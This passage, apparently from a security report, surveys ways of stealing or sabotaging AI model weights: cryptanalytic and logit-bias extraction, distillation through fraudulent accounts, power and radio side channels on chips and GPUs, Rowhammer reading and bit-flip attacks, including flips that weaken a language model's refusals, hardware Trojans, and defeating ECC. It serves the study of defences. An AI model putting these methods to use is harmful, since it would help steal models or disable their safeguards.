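Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed for these attacks. They reasoned that if two neurons have similar weights, they will tend to switch at nearly the same place, and the attacker will measure a mixture of both. Their training method therefore penalises differences between neurons in the same layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert^2$$

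The first term measures the model's errors on its normal task. The second adds up the squared differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons, and $\lambda$ sets how much this sum counts. The model needs no extra computation after training. Accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent in the researchers' tests. NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025) reports that networks that attackers could previously extract in 14 minutes to four hours resisted attacks lasting days. Aysu said in the same announcement that cryptanalytic attacks "are already happening", but the published examples are researchers' tests on small networks.

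The defence worked against the attack as it existed then, though not for the reason Kurian and Aysu gave. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, examined where neurons switched in six protected networks. At the three smallest step sizes they tried, no measurement crossed the switching points of two first-layer neurons at once. At the next size up, 15 of about 300,000 measurements did so in one network, and none did in the other five. An attacker who takes small enough steps can still measure neurons one at a time.

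The attack collects measurements at many critical points and then sorts them by neuron, and the sorting had failed. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the original program treated two measurements as a match if just ten of their rescaled weights agreed. Measurements from similar neurons easily met that standard, so the program merged all the neurons in a layer into one.

Wu and colleagues changed the matching rule to compare all the weights the two measurements have in common, and also to check the offsets. Recovery of the first layer, up to scale and sign, rose from 0 to 100 per cent on all six networks, with errors of at most one part in five million. They did not extract the complete networks, the widest of which had 64 neurons per layer. But the setup Kurian and Aysu recommend protects only the first layer, because they assume the attacker cannot get past it.

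Rounding the outputs has not been much more effective. Wu and colleagues report that Noman and others got around it by measuring over larger intervals.

### The last layer of a production language model

A different attack starts at the model's last layer. At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is its hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to give one score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192.

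Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of two, and its third logit is always the sum of the first two. Its answers might be (3, 1, 4), (2, 5, 7) and (−1, 2, 1). Each answer contains three numbers, but all the answers lie on one plane through the origin. Someone who noticed this would know that only two numbers inside the model were varying, so its hidden width was two.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did the same with thousands of dimensions. They sent random prompts and put the resulting lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, writes the matrix as

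$$Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how far the answers spread along each one. Outside the model's subspace, the only spread comes from rounding error, so those singular values are close to zero. Counting the large values gives $h$. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising once the attackers had sent 2,048 prompts, a number equal to the model's true width.

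The same calculation also gives most of the information in the last layer. The matrix $U\Sigma$ equals $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. In the three-token example, the attacker knows the plane but not which two directions within it the model uses. No number of queries can fully determine these directions, because changing them and adjusting the rest of the model to match would leave every answer the same. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a 2026 follow-up, describes how to use the model's final rescaling step to restrict $G$ to rotations and reflections.

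No commercial service returned full lists of logits, but OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's logit through a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to raise four chosen tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fifth for comparison. Each query gave them the logits of the four tokens relative to the fifth. They tried the attack on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

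| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the whole layer only for ada and babbage and later deleted the data.

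The last layer is a small part of a large model, making up about 0.4 per cent of the parameters in the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. But the width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. One fix the team suggests is to stop customers from using logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same query. Hiding the probabilities is not enough, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a different token comes out on top. That took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when probabilities were visible. Removing logit bias stops the attacks the team tested, but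 some customers use it to control what the model writes.

They also suggest adding random noise to the logits, but enough noise to hinder the attack also makes the model less useful. If the service draws fresh noise for every answer, an attacker can repeat each query and average out the noise, however good the random number generator is.

### Distillation copies behaviour

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's answers without recovering the teacher's weights. The student can have a different architecture, and its weights come from its own training. Some tests for copied models compare weight files, but the student's and teacher's files would not match even if the models answered alike. Distillation also works on models far too large for the attacks above, because the imitator needs only useful examples of what the model does.

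In February 2026, companies reported that this was happening on a large scale. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Google also described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

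The September advisory went further and listed which models each company had used. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. Their complaint is that the six companies evaded restrictions and broke the terms of use to do it. According to the agencies, the companies:

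- reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from;
- bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers;
- switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one;
- collected the models' written-out reasoning as well as their final answers;
- checked the quality of the answers, in case a provider was deliberately making them worse.

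The advisory says that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. It calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

Some of the advisory's details do not fit together. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the dates given can't be right for every model on the list. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems call for caution about the details, but they don't disprove the main accusation, which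 agrees with what the American companies had already reported. The Chinese side has disputed the advisory, according to an article on a Japanese security news site, *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど* (三村, 2026).

The agencies recommend that American AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend that companies share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, since each sees only part of a campaign that uses several routes. Finally, they recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators, so that the data is less useful for training. This could also harm honest customers, since those wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

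## Reading weights from chips, memory and devices

A chip has to calculate with the unencrypted weights, and its power use and the radio waves it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Anyone who can measure one of these side channels may be able to work out the weights without opening the file. Other attackers get the weights from memory, from the wires between chips or from an app, and a dishonest manufacturer can build a chip that transmits them.

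### Guessing a weight from the power it uses

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret 4-bit weight, a whole number from 0 to 15, by inputs that the attacker knows, and stores each product in binary. On many chips, power use rises with the number of 1s in the stored value, called its Hamming weight. On others, it depends more on how many bits change when one value overwrites another.

The attacker sends the inputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and measures the power during each multiplication. For each of the 16 possible weights, the attacker then predicts the number of 1s in the binary form of each product. If the weight is 11, the products are 11, 33, 55, 77 and 99. In binary these are 1011, 100001, 110111, 1001101 and 1100011, which contain 3, 2, 5, 4 and 4 ones.

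The last step is to compare the predictions $h_i$ with the measurements $t_i$, using the correlation coefficient

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. A value near 1 means that the two rise and fall together. With some made-up measurements, four of the guesses compare as follows:

| | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 9 | Correlation |
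|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 6.1 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.8 | |
| Ones if the weight is 11 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.998 |
| Ones if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.855 |
| Ones if the weight is 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.291 |
| Ones if the weight is 13 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.224 |

The attacker keeps the guess with the strongest correlation, which is 11 in this example. This is called correlation power analysis, and *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes the same steps. The method works equally well on radio emissions.

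Some weights are harder to tell apart. The guesses 3, 6 and 12 all give the same predictions, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits along. To separate them, the attacker has to look at a later step, when the chip adds the product to a running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

The running total also lets the attacker recover a neuron's weights one at a time. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can predict the second total for every guess at the second weight, then do the same for each later weight. For nine 16-bit weights this takes about 590,000 guesses, while guessing all nine together would take $2^{144}$. Real measurements are much noisier than those in the table, so an attacker may need thousands or millions of recordings, known as traces.

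### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Early work targeted microcontrollers, the small, slow processors in household devices. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) estimated weights to within 0.01 and worked out the number of layers and neurons. They identified each neuron's activation function, such as ReLU, from how long it took to run. They describe attacks on an 8-bit and a 32-bit chip, but Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), reviewing the field in *TPUXtract*, say that the attack on the 32-bit chip failed to extract the weights.

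Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of a weight. They first ran 500 networks with known random weights on a microcontroller and recorded 50,000 power traces to learn how its power use varies with the number of 1 bits. They then loaded a network with a fixed weight and looked for the value that best explained the new traces. To avoid testing all 4.3 billion possible values, they began with the leading bits and refined the most promising candidates. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

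The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The network was tiny, the target was a single weight in the first layer, and the chip signalled when the calculation began. Fillo and colleagues also learned how the device behaved on the same circuit board they attacked. A thief would normally have to learn on a different copy, which may not behave identically.

GPUs are harder to attack because they do many calculations at once, and each adds noise to the others. *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* (Potluri and Koushanfar, 2024) reports that about 64 per cent of published work on hardware attacks and defences concerns chips that calculate one step at a time, although most commercial AI hardware works in parallel.

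In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its emissions. They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers meant for products such as cameras and drones. After removing the heatsink, they held a probe near the capacitors that supply the chip with power. On the older board, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. They needed up to 20 million traces, and spent ten days collecting them and another day or two aligning them. On the newer board, they extracted 316 parameters with at most three million traces.

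The calculation afterwards took about six minutes per weight on the older board. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years, but an attacker could divide the work among many machines. On the newer board, deeper layers also combine four 8-bit weights in a single instruction, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits at a time. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract a full model but thought a well-funded company or a state could. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access.

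Some of the same researchers later made the attack much faster. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) targets Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia GPUs that do most of the computation in large models. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and several threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at once. Earlier attacks predicted the power used by one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* instead adds up the predictions for all the threads that use the weight. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the newer Jetson board, typically with a few hundred thousand traces or fewer. For one weight, combining measurements from three moments in each run cut the number to about 10,000. To make the guessing manageable, they set three out of every four inputs to zero.

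Horvath and colleagues also tried the attack with an antenna one metre away, behind a sheet of glass. The target was an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They assumed they knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one of the model's matrices, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. This shows that information about the weights reaches the antenna, but they say exploiting it is not yet practical. Setting inputs to zero doesn't work here, because language models take only words as input.

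These attackers first need to know the model's architecture, and *TPUXtract* shows how to get it. Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models in small devices. They loaded every plausible version of the first layer, measured the emissions from each, and kept the one that best matched the victim's trace. They repeated this layer by layer. Each layer had up to 5,530 possible versions and took about three hours, so a 75-layer model would take more than nine days. The method recovered the layers' settings with 99.91 per cent accuracy but recovered no weights. The team assumed the attacker could guess some of the connections that skip layers.

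An attacker on a shared server may not need a probe. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) reviews attacks in which tenants run ordinary software and time how long the shared hardware takes to respond. In one attack, delays when a GPU switched between customers' jobs revealed the sizes of a model's layers.

### Masking and shuffling

Power analysis works because the attacker can predict the values inside the chip. Masking makes them unpredictable by splitting each secret value into random pieces, called shares. To protect the weight 11, a chip working with numbers from 0 to 15 might draw the random number 6 and store the shares 6 and 5. On the next run it might draw 14 and store 14 and 13, which add up to 27, or 11 once the count wraps around at 16. The chip multiplies each share by the input separately:

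$$w = r + m, \qquad wx = rx + mx$$

Here $r$ is the random share and $m$ is the remainder. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number, so the attacker learns nothing about $w$ from that share's effect on power use.

Masking fails if the chip keeps using the same $r$, because both shares are then fixed numbers, and the attacker can recover each one like an ordinary weight and add them. Fresh shares for every run are still not enough, because some operations, such as ReLU, depend on the whole sum. The chip has to compute these without ever combining the shares in one place, which takes more random numbers. Masking therefore needs fresh random bits at every step, and it fails if the attacker can predict them, as a later section on weak generators explains.

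Splitting each weight into two shares doubles the number of multiplications and adds extra work for ReLU. A model with a million 8-bit weights that processes 30 images a second would need 240 million random bits a second just to split its weights afresh for each image. Horvath and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be unacceptable in real-time systems.

A known attack on masking combines measurements from the two moments when the chip handles the two shares, because the measurements together still depend on the weight. This usually takes many more traces than attacking an unmasked chip. *Kraken* applies the same technique to unmasked chips, where combining measurements from several moments reduces the number of traces needed.

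Shuffling is a defence with less overhead, in which the chip does the multiplications in a new random order on each run. With nine weights, the chip processes the one the attacker wants at a given moment in only a ninth of the runs, so the correlation at that moment falls to about a ninth of its original value. The number of traces needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many. Adding up the measurements from all nine moments can reduce this to about nine times as many. Shuffling slows the attack but doesn't stop it, and it needs new random numbers for each run.

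Some defences need no randomness. Horvath and colleagues suggest starting the running total at the neuron's bias instead of at zero. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. Metal shielding would stop an attack carried out from across a room, but a thief who owns the device can open it.

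Kurian and colleagues propose defending against *TPUXtract* by adding dummy operations between randomly chosen layers, so that the victim's trace no longer lines up with the attacker's. Defences that make the calculation slightly approximate are less secure than they looked. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks one, MACPruning.

### Reading a neighbour's memory with Rowhammer

Hammering rows of memory can flip bits in the row next to them, as the first section described. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the data above and below it, so an attacker can infer that data by checking whether the cell flips.

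Suppose the attacker owns a row containing a weak cell that holds a 0, and gets the system to put copies of the victim's data in the rows on either side. The attacker then hammers those two rows. The attacker's 0 is likely to become a 1 if the victim's bits directly above and below it are 1s, and stays 0 if they are 0s. The attacker learns the victim's bit by checking their own cell, without reading or changing the victim's memory.

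*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used this to steal weights from image classifiers. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the model and knows its architecture, but can't see its outputs. The attack recovers only some of the bits, and the missing ones matter. VGG-11, which they tested, has 1,056 million bits when stored at eight bits per weight, so an attacker who recovered 90 per cent of them would still lack more than 100 million.

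Rakin and colleagues filled the gaps by training a substitute model. The stolen bits limit the values each weight can have. For example, an 8-bit weight that can range from −128 to 127 must lie between 64 and 127 if its first two bits are 0 and 1. Training penalises both wrong answers and the distance of each weight from the middle of its range, here 95.5. This requires some training data, and they assumed that up to 10 per cent of the victim's was public.

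The substitutes reached more than 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Rakin and colleagues also used them to attack the victim model with slightly altered pictures, which cut its accuracy to 1 or 2 per cent, about as low as an attacker with all the weights could get it. Knowing only the first bit of the weights was enough to make such pictures.

The attack needs memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, and Rakin and colleagues considered the older DDR3 and DDR4 generations. Encrypting memory would also help, because the attacker would recover only encrypted bits and learn nothing useful about the weights from them. GPU memory can leak too, as the next section explains in describing the GPUBreach attack.

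### Tapping the wires between chips

Someone with physical access can also read the weights as they travel between chips. Rakin and colleagues mention an earlier attack that recovered a whole model by recording unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and its GPU. The attacker doesn't have to infer or guess the weights, because they are sent as plain numbers. Encrypting the traffic prevents this as long as the keys stay secret (see the later section on trusted execution environments).

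Phones and other small devices have a similar weakness. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) points out that modern models don't fit in the memory inside a phone's AI processor. The processor therefore has to fetch the weights from a separate memory chip, and an attacker can monitor the connection. Most ways of encrypting this memory make each access slower.

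Encryption also leaves memory addresses visible, and these can reveal the model's architecture. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe an earlier attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh. Each layer writes its results to memory, and the next layer reads them. The first time the processor reads an address it has just written, the attacker knows a new layer has begun. The attacker then counts the addresses to find the size of each layer's inputs, outputs and weights.

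In an image network, a layer with square filters $f$ pixels wide, $d_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $d_{\text{out}}$ output channels has $f^2 \times d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ weights. If the attacker counts 288 weights and one input channel, the layer could have 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels or eight of 6 × 6, for example. The sizes of the inputs and outputs rule out most of these combinations. For four test networks with four to eight layers, between one and eight possible designs remained, so an attacker could train them all and keep the best.

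Oblivious RAM is a general defence that makes the pattern of memory accesses independent of what the program is doing. But each access the program makes then takes at least $\log N$ memory accesses on average, where $N$ is the number of addresses. For a million addresses that is about 20, which is impractical for neural networks because memory already limits their speed.

Liu and colleagues hide only the most revealing part of the pattern. Around each boundary between layers, the processor moves the data to randomly chosen addresses and adds dummy reads and writes. It also scrambles the whole memory layout once, when the model is prepared. In simulations, this increased the number of possible designs by many orders of magnitude. It increased memory accesses by 4 to 39 per cent on average, depending on how much data the processor moved, and by 88 per cent in the worst case. The attacker must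 not be able to predict the new addresses, so this defence also relies on secret random numbers. The weights still need encryption, because the defence hides only the architecture.

### Taking the model out of an app

Getting a model out of a phone app can be much easier, because the phone's owner can take the app apart and copy any unencrypted weights exactly. If the developer has encrypted the model, the app still has to decrypt it before using it, so the owner can run the app and copy the weights from memory. Randomness in the encryption doesn't prevent this, because the app itself supplies the key.

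Goldstein and colleagues propose keeping the key in the AI processor instead. The developer swaps the positions of some of the model's filters, the small blocks of weights that image networks use to detect shapes, and the processor puts them back in order as it loads them. A thief who copies the file gets every weight, but some in the wrong place. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model and can give each customer a different arrangement and key.

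Scrambling the filters with a 32-bit key lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, by about 62 percentage points. AlexNet and ResNet18 lost only 22 and 17 points, so a stolen copy of either would still work fairly often. A thief with some suitable data might also be able to repair the model by training it further, as Brown and colleagues did with the compressed models described earlier.

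### A chip that broadcasts its own weights

All these attackers need access to a device that works as its designers intended. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the chip's designer or manufacturer adds a hardware Trojan, a small hidden circuit that reads the weights from the chip's memory and leaks them through its Wi-Fi signal. The thief only needs to be within radio range, typically 30 to 50 metres indoors.

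Wi-Fi sends data in short frames, each beginning with a fixed pattern of 12 radio tones that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan uses eight of these tones to send one byte of the weights, making a tone 15 per cent weaker for a 1 and leaving it unchanged for a 0. The thief's receiver compares the eight tones with the other four. Ordinary receivers discard the pattern after synchronising, and the change caused no measurable increase in their errors.

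A full-sized frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds, so the Trojan can leak about 3,105 bytes a second. Barbaza and colleagues calculated the time needed for one copy of each model they tested:

| Model | Task | Size | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | Reading handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit | Reading handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
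| YOLO11n | Finding objects in pictures | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network | Recognising gestures | 17.0 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying pictures | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

These times assume the device transmits constantly. If a camera transmitted for only ten minutes each hour, the largest model would take almost 12 hours to extract. Even at the full rate, the 140 GB language model described earlier would take about 17 months, so the attack mainly threatens the small models that run on such devices.

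With a strong signal, one copy was accurate enough for the stolen models to work as well as the originals. With a weaker but usable signal, about seven bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, and every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5 became much less accurate. The thief can correct these errors by recording several copies and taking the most common value of each bit. Nine copies were enough for all the models, and recording nine copies of the largest takes nearly 18 hours.

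Barbaza and colleagues tested the radio link on real hardware, but their circuit board had no room for an AI processor, so they supplied the weights from outside. The experiment shows that the hidden channel works, but they have not yet built a complete chip that steals its own model. The Trojan raised use of the board's logic from 31 to 32 per cent, and it would be hard to find by inspecting a finished chip. Comparing the chip with one known to be free of the Trojan could help, but a customer is unlikely to have one.

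Software trained on examples of hidden radio channels can detect this one, though it may miss a new design. Masking would not help if the chip kept both shares in memory, because the Trojan could read and transmit both.

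## Changing weights by flipping bits in memory

*DeepSteal* used Rowhammer to read weights, but the technique can also alter them. An attacker who only wants the model to fail may need to flip very few bits, sometimes just one.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

FP16, a 16-bit format for weights, stores a number in three parts: a sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that spell out a whole number $E$, and ten fraction bits that spell out $F$. Apart from a few special cases, these stand for

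$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{1024}\right)$$

For a weight of 0.5, $E$ is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would hardly affect the model's output.

Most weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536. In the small layer from the first section, changing the weight 0.5 to 32,768 raises the first output from 0.6 to 32,768.1. This output is then far larger than the other numbers in every later calculation that uses it. BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

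INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, limits how far one flip can change a weight. Its top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. The software multiplies these whole numbers by a scale chosen for the layer, so a flipped weight can be badly wrong but must stay between −128 and 127 times that scale. Attackers have therefore usually needed several carefully chosen flips to ruin an INT8 model.

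### Searching for the most damaging bits

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, worked out how to choose. Their attacker has a copy of the weights and a small batch of inputs. The search relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and on its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly. For bit $i$ of an INT8 weight, the effect on the loss $L$ is

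$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \times 2^i$$

except that for the top bit the multiplier is −128.

Suppose the weight is 3 and the loss falls by 0.02 for each step the weight rises. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 128 steps, so the predicted loss rises by 2.56. Flipping the lowest bit turns 3 into 2 and adds only 0.02 to the predicted loss. Flipping the second bit from the top raises the weight by 64, which should reduce the loss by 1.28.

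These predictions treat the loss as linear, which is a poor assumption for a jump of 128 steps, so the search uses them only to rank the bits. In each layer, it flips the best candidates, runs the batch of inputs, records the loss and restores the bits. After trying every layer, it keeps the change that raised the loss most. It then recalculates the gradients, because one flip alters the effect of the next, and repeats the process until the model is useless.

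Flipping 13 bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. This 2019 result came from changing the bits in software, but later attacks still use the same kind of ranking.

Flipping a single bit among a language model's billions of weights can push its score on the MMLU exam below the level of guessing. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, found such bits in Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models, in both BF16 and INT8. They searched only for flips that left the weight within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large values would miss the change.

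Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, tried to raise the operator's costs instead. A language model normally ends an answer by producing a special stop token, and they looked for flips that made this token less likely. As few as three flips kept a LLaMA3 model writing until it reached the 2,048-token limit on every test prompt. Both of these attacks on language models were simulated in software. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, reported that flips in real GPU memory also weakened a language model's refusals.

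### Eight flips on a workstation card

An attacker hammering real memory has much less choice about which bits to change than one editing a file. A bit flips only if its cell is weak, and the weak cells are scattered unpredictably across the chip. The attacker has to find these cells and then get the victim's weights stored in them.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. Programs can't see where data physically sits in an Nvidia GPU's memory, so the researchers timed pairs of memory reads to find rows in the same bank, a block of rows that can have only one row open at a time. Because reading GPU memory takes about four times as long as reading a computer's main memory, they ran many threads in parallel. This gave almost 500,000 row activations between refreshes, about five times as many as a single thread could manage.

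The memory has a built-in defence, Target Row Refresh, which detects rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so the team also activated decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows used in the attack.

Lin and colleagues found eight weak bits in four banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Even so few bits can be enough for an attack, because one bit in every 16 in an FP16 model is a top exponent bit, and flipping that bit in almost any weight does enough damage. The attacker therefore hardly needs a gradient search. They report that a single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to below 1 per cent, in one case from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

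In this experiment, the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow, and ECC was off. ECC would have corrected all eight flips. Nvidia recommended turning it on, although on this card it uses 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow a model by up to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues later found two cloud providers that offered GPUs of this kind with ECC off by default.

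### From one flipped bit to all of memory

In 2026 three teams attacked page tables instead of the weights. A page table translates a program's own page numbers into the locations of physical blocks of memory, called frames. A program can't reach a frame that is missing from its table, which keeps customers out of each other's memory. Nvidia GPUs store these tables in the same memory as customers' data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in the tables.

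Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to frame 6 (0110 in binary). If the first bit flips, the entry points to frame 14 (1110). If frame 14 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write to that table like ordinary data and make its entries point anywhere, which lets them read and change everything on the card.

*GPUBreach* did this on an RTX A6000 with ECC off and tried several uses for it. One was copying the weights of language models from four families, which took around 90 seconds for each model of about 16 GB. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, were enough to match each copy to its family, even after further training. *GPUBreach* did not run a stolen copy, and a thief would still have to get the file out of the data centre. But reading weights this way is far faster than inferring them one bit at a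 time, as in *DeepSteal*.

They also found a way to ruin a model without changing its weights. cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices, contains 5,436 branch instructions, the points where a program decides what to do next. Disabling one of them reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and changed their running time by less than 7 per cent. In another test, the team recovered a secret encryption key from GPU memory in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key was in memory for less than a thousandth of a second each time.

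The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the computer's main memory too. Entries in a GPU page table can point to main memory as well as to the card's own memory, which gives an attacker who alters them control of the whole machine. A part of the computer called the IOMMU can restrict which areas of main memory a device can use. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, because Nvidia's driver trusted values that the GPU had written into the area it was allowed to use.

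GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. More flips help the attacker because only some fall on a useful part of a page table entry, but Wan notes in *GeForge* that one suitable flip is enough.

### How three flips get past error correction

ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware work out which bit has changed. In a small version, the hardware numbers seven bits from 1 to 7 and adds an eighth so that the total number of 1s is even. It also sets three of the seven so that the positions of all the 1s, written in binary, cancel out column by column, with two 1s in a column making 0. When a bit flips, they no longer cancel:

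- If bit 5 flips, the columns give 101, which is 5. The total number of 1s is now odd, so the hardware concludes that one bit has changed and flips bit 5 back.
- If bits 3 and 5 flip, 011 and 101 combine to give 110, which is 6. But the number of 1s is still even, so the hardware can tell that two bits are wrong. It doesn't know which two, and reports an error that it can't correct.
- If bits 1, 3 and 5 flip, the columns give 111, which is 7, and the number of 1s is odd. This looks exactly like a single flip of bit 7. The hardware "corrects" bit 7, which was right, and leaves four wrong bits without raising an alarm.

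The Nvidia cards in these studies protect each 16 bytes of data with one extra byte, so an attacker has to flip at least two bits within the same 16 bytes. This was very unlikely when a gigabyte contained only a few dozen weak bits.

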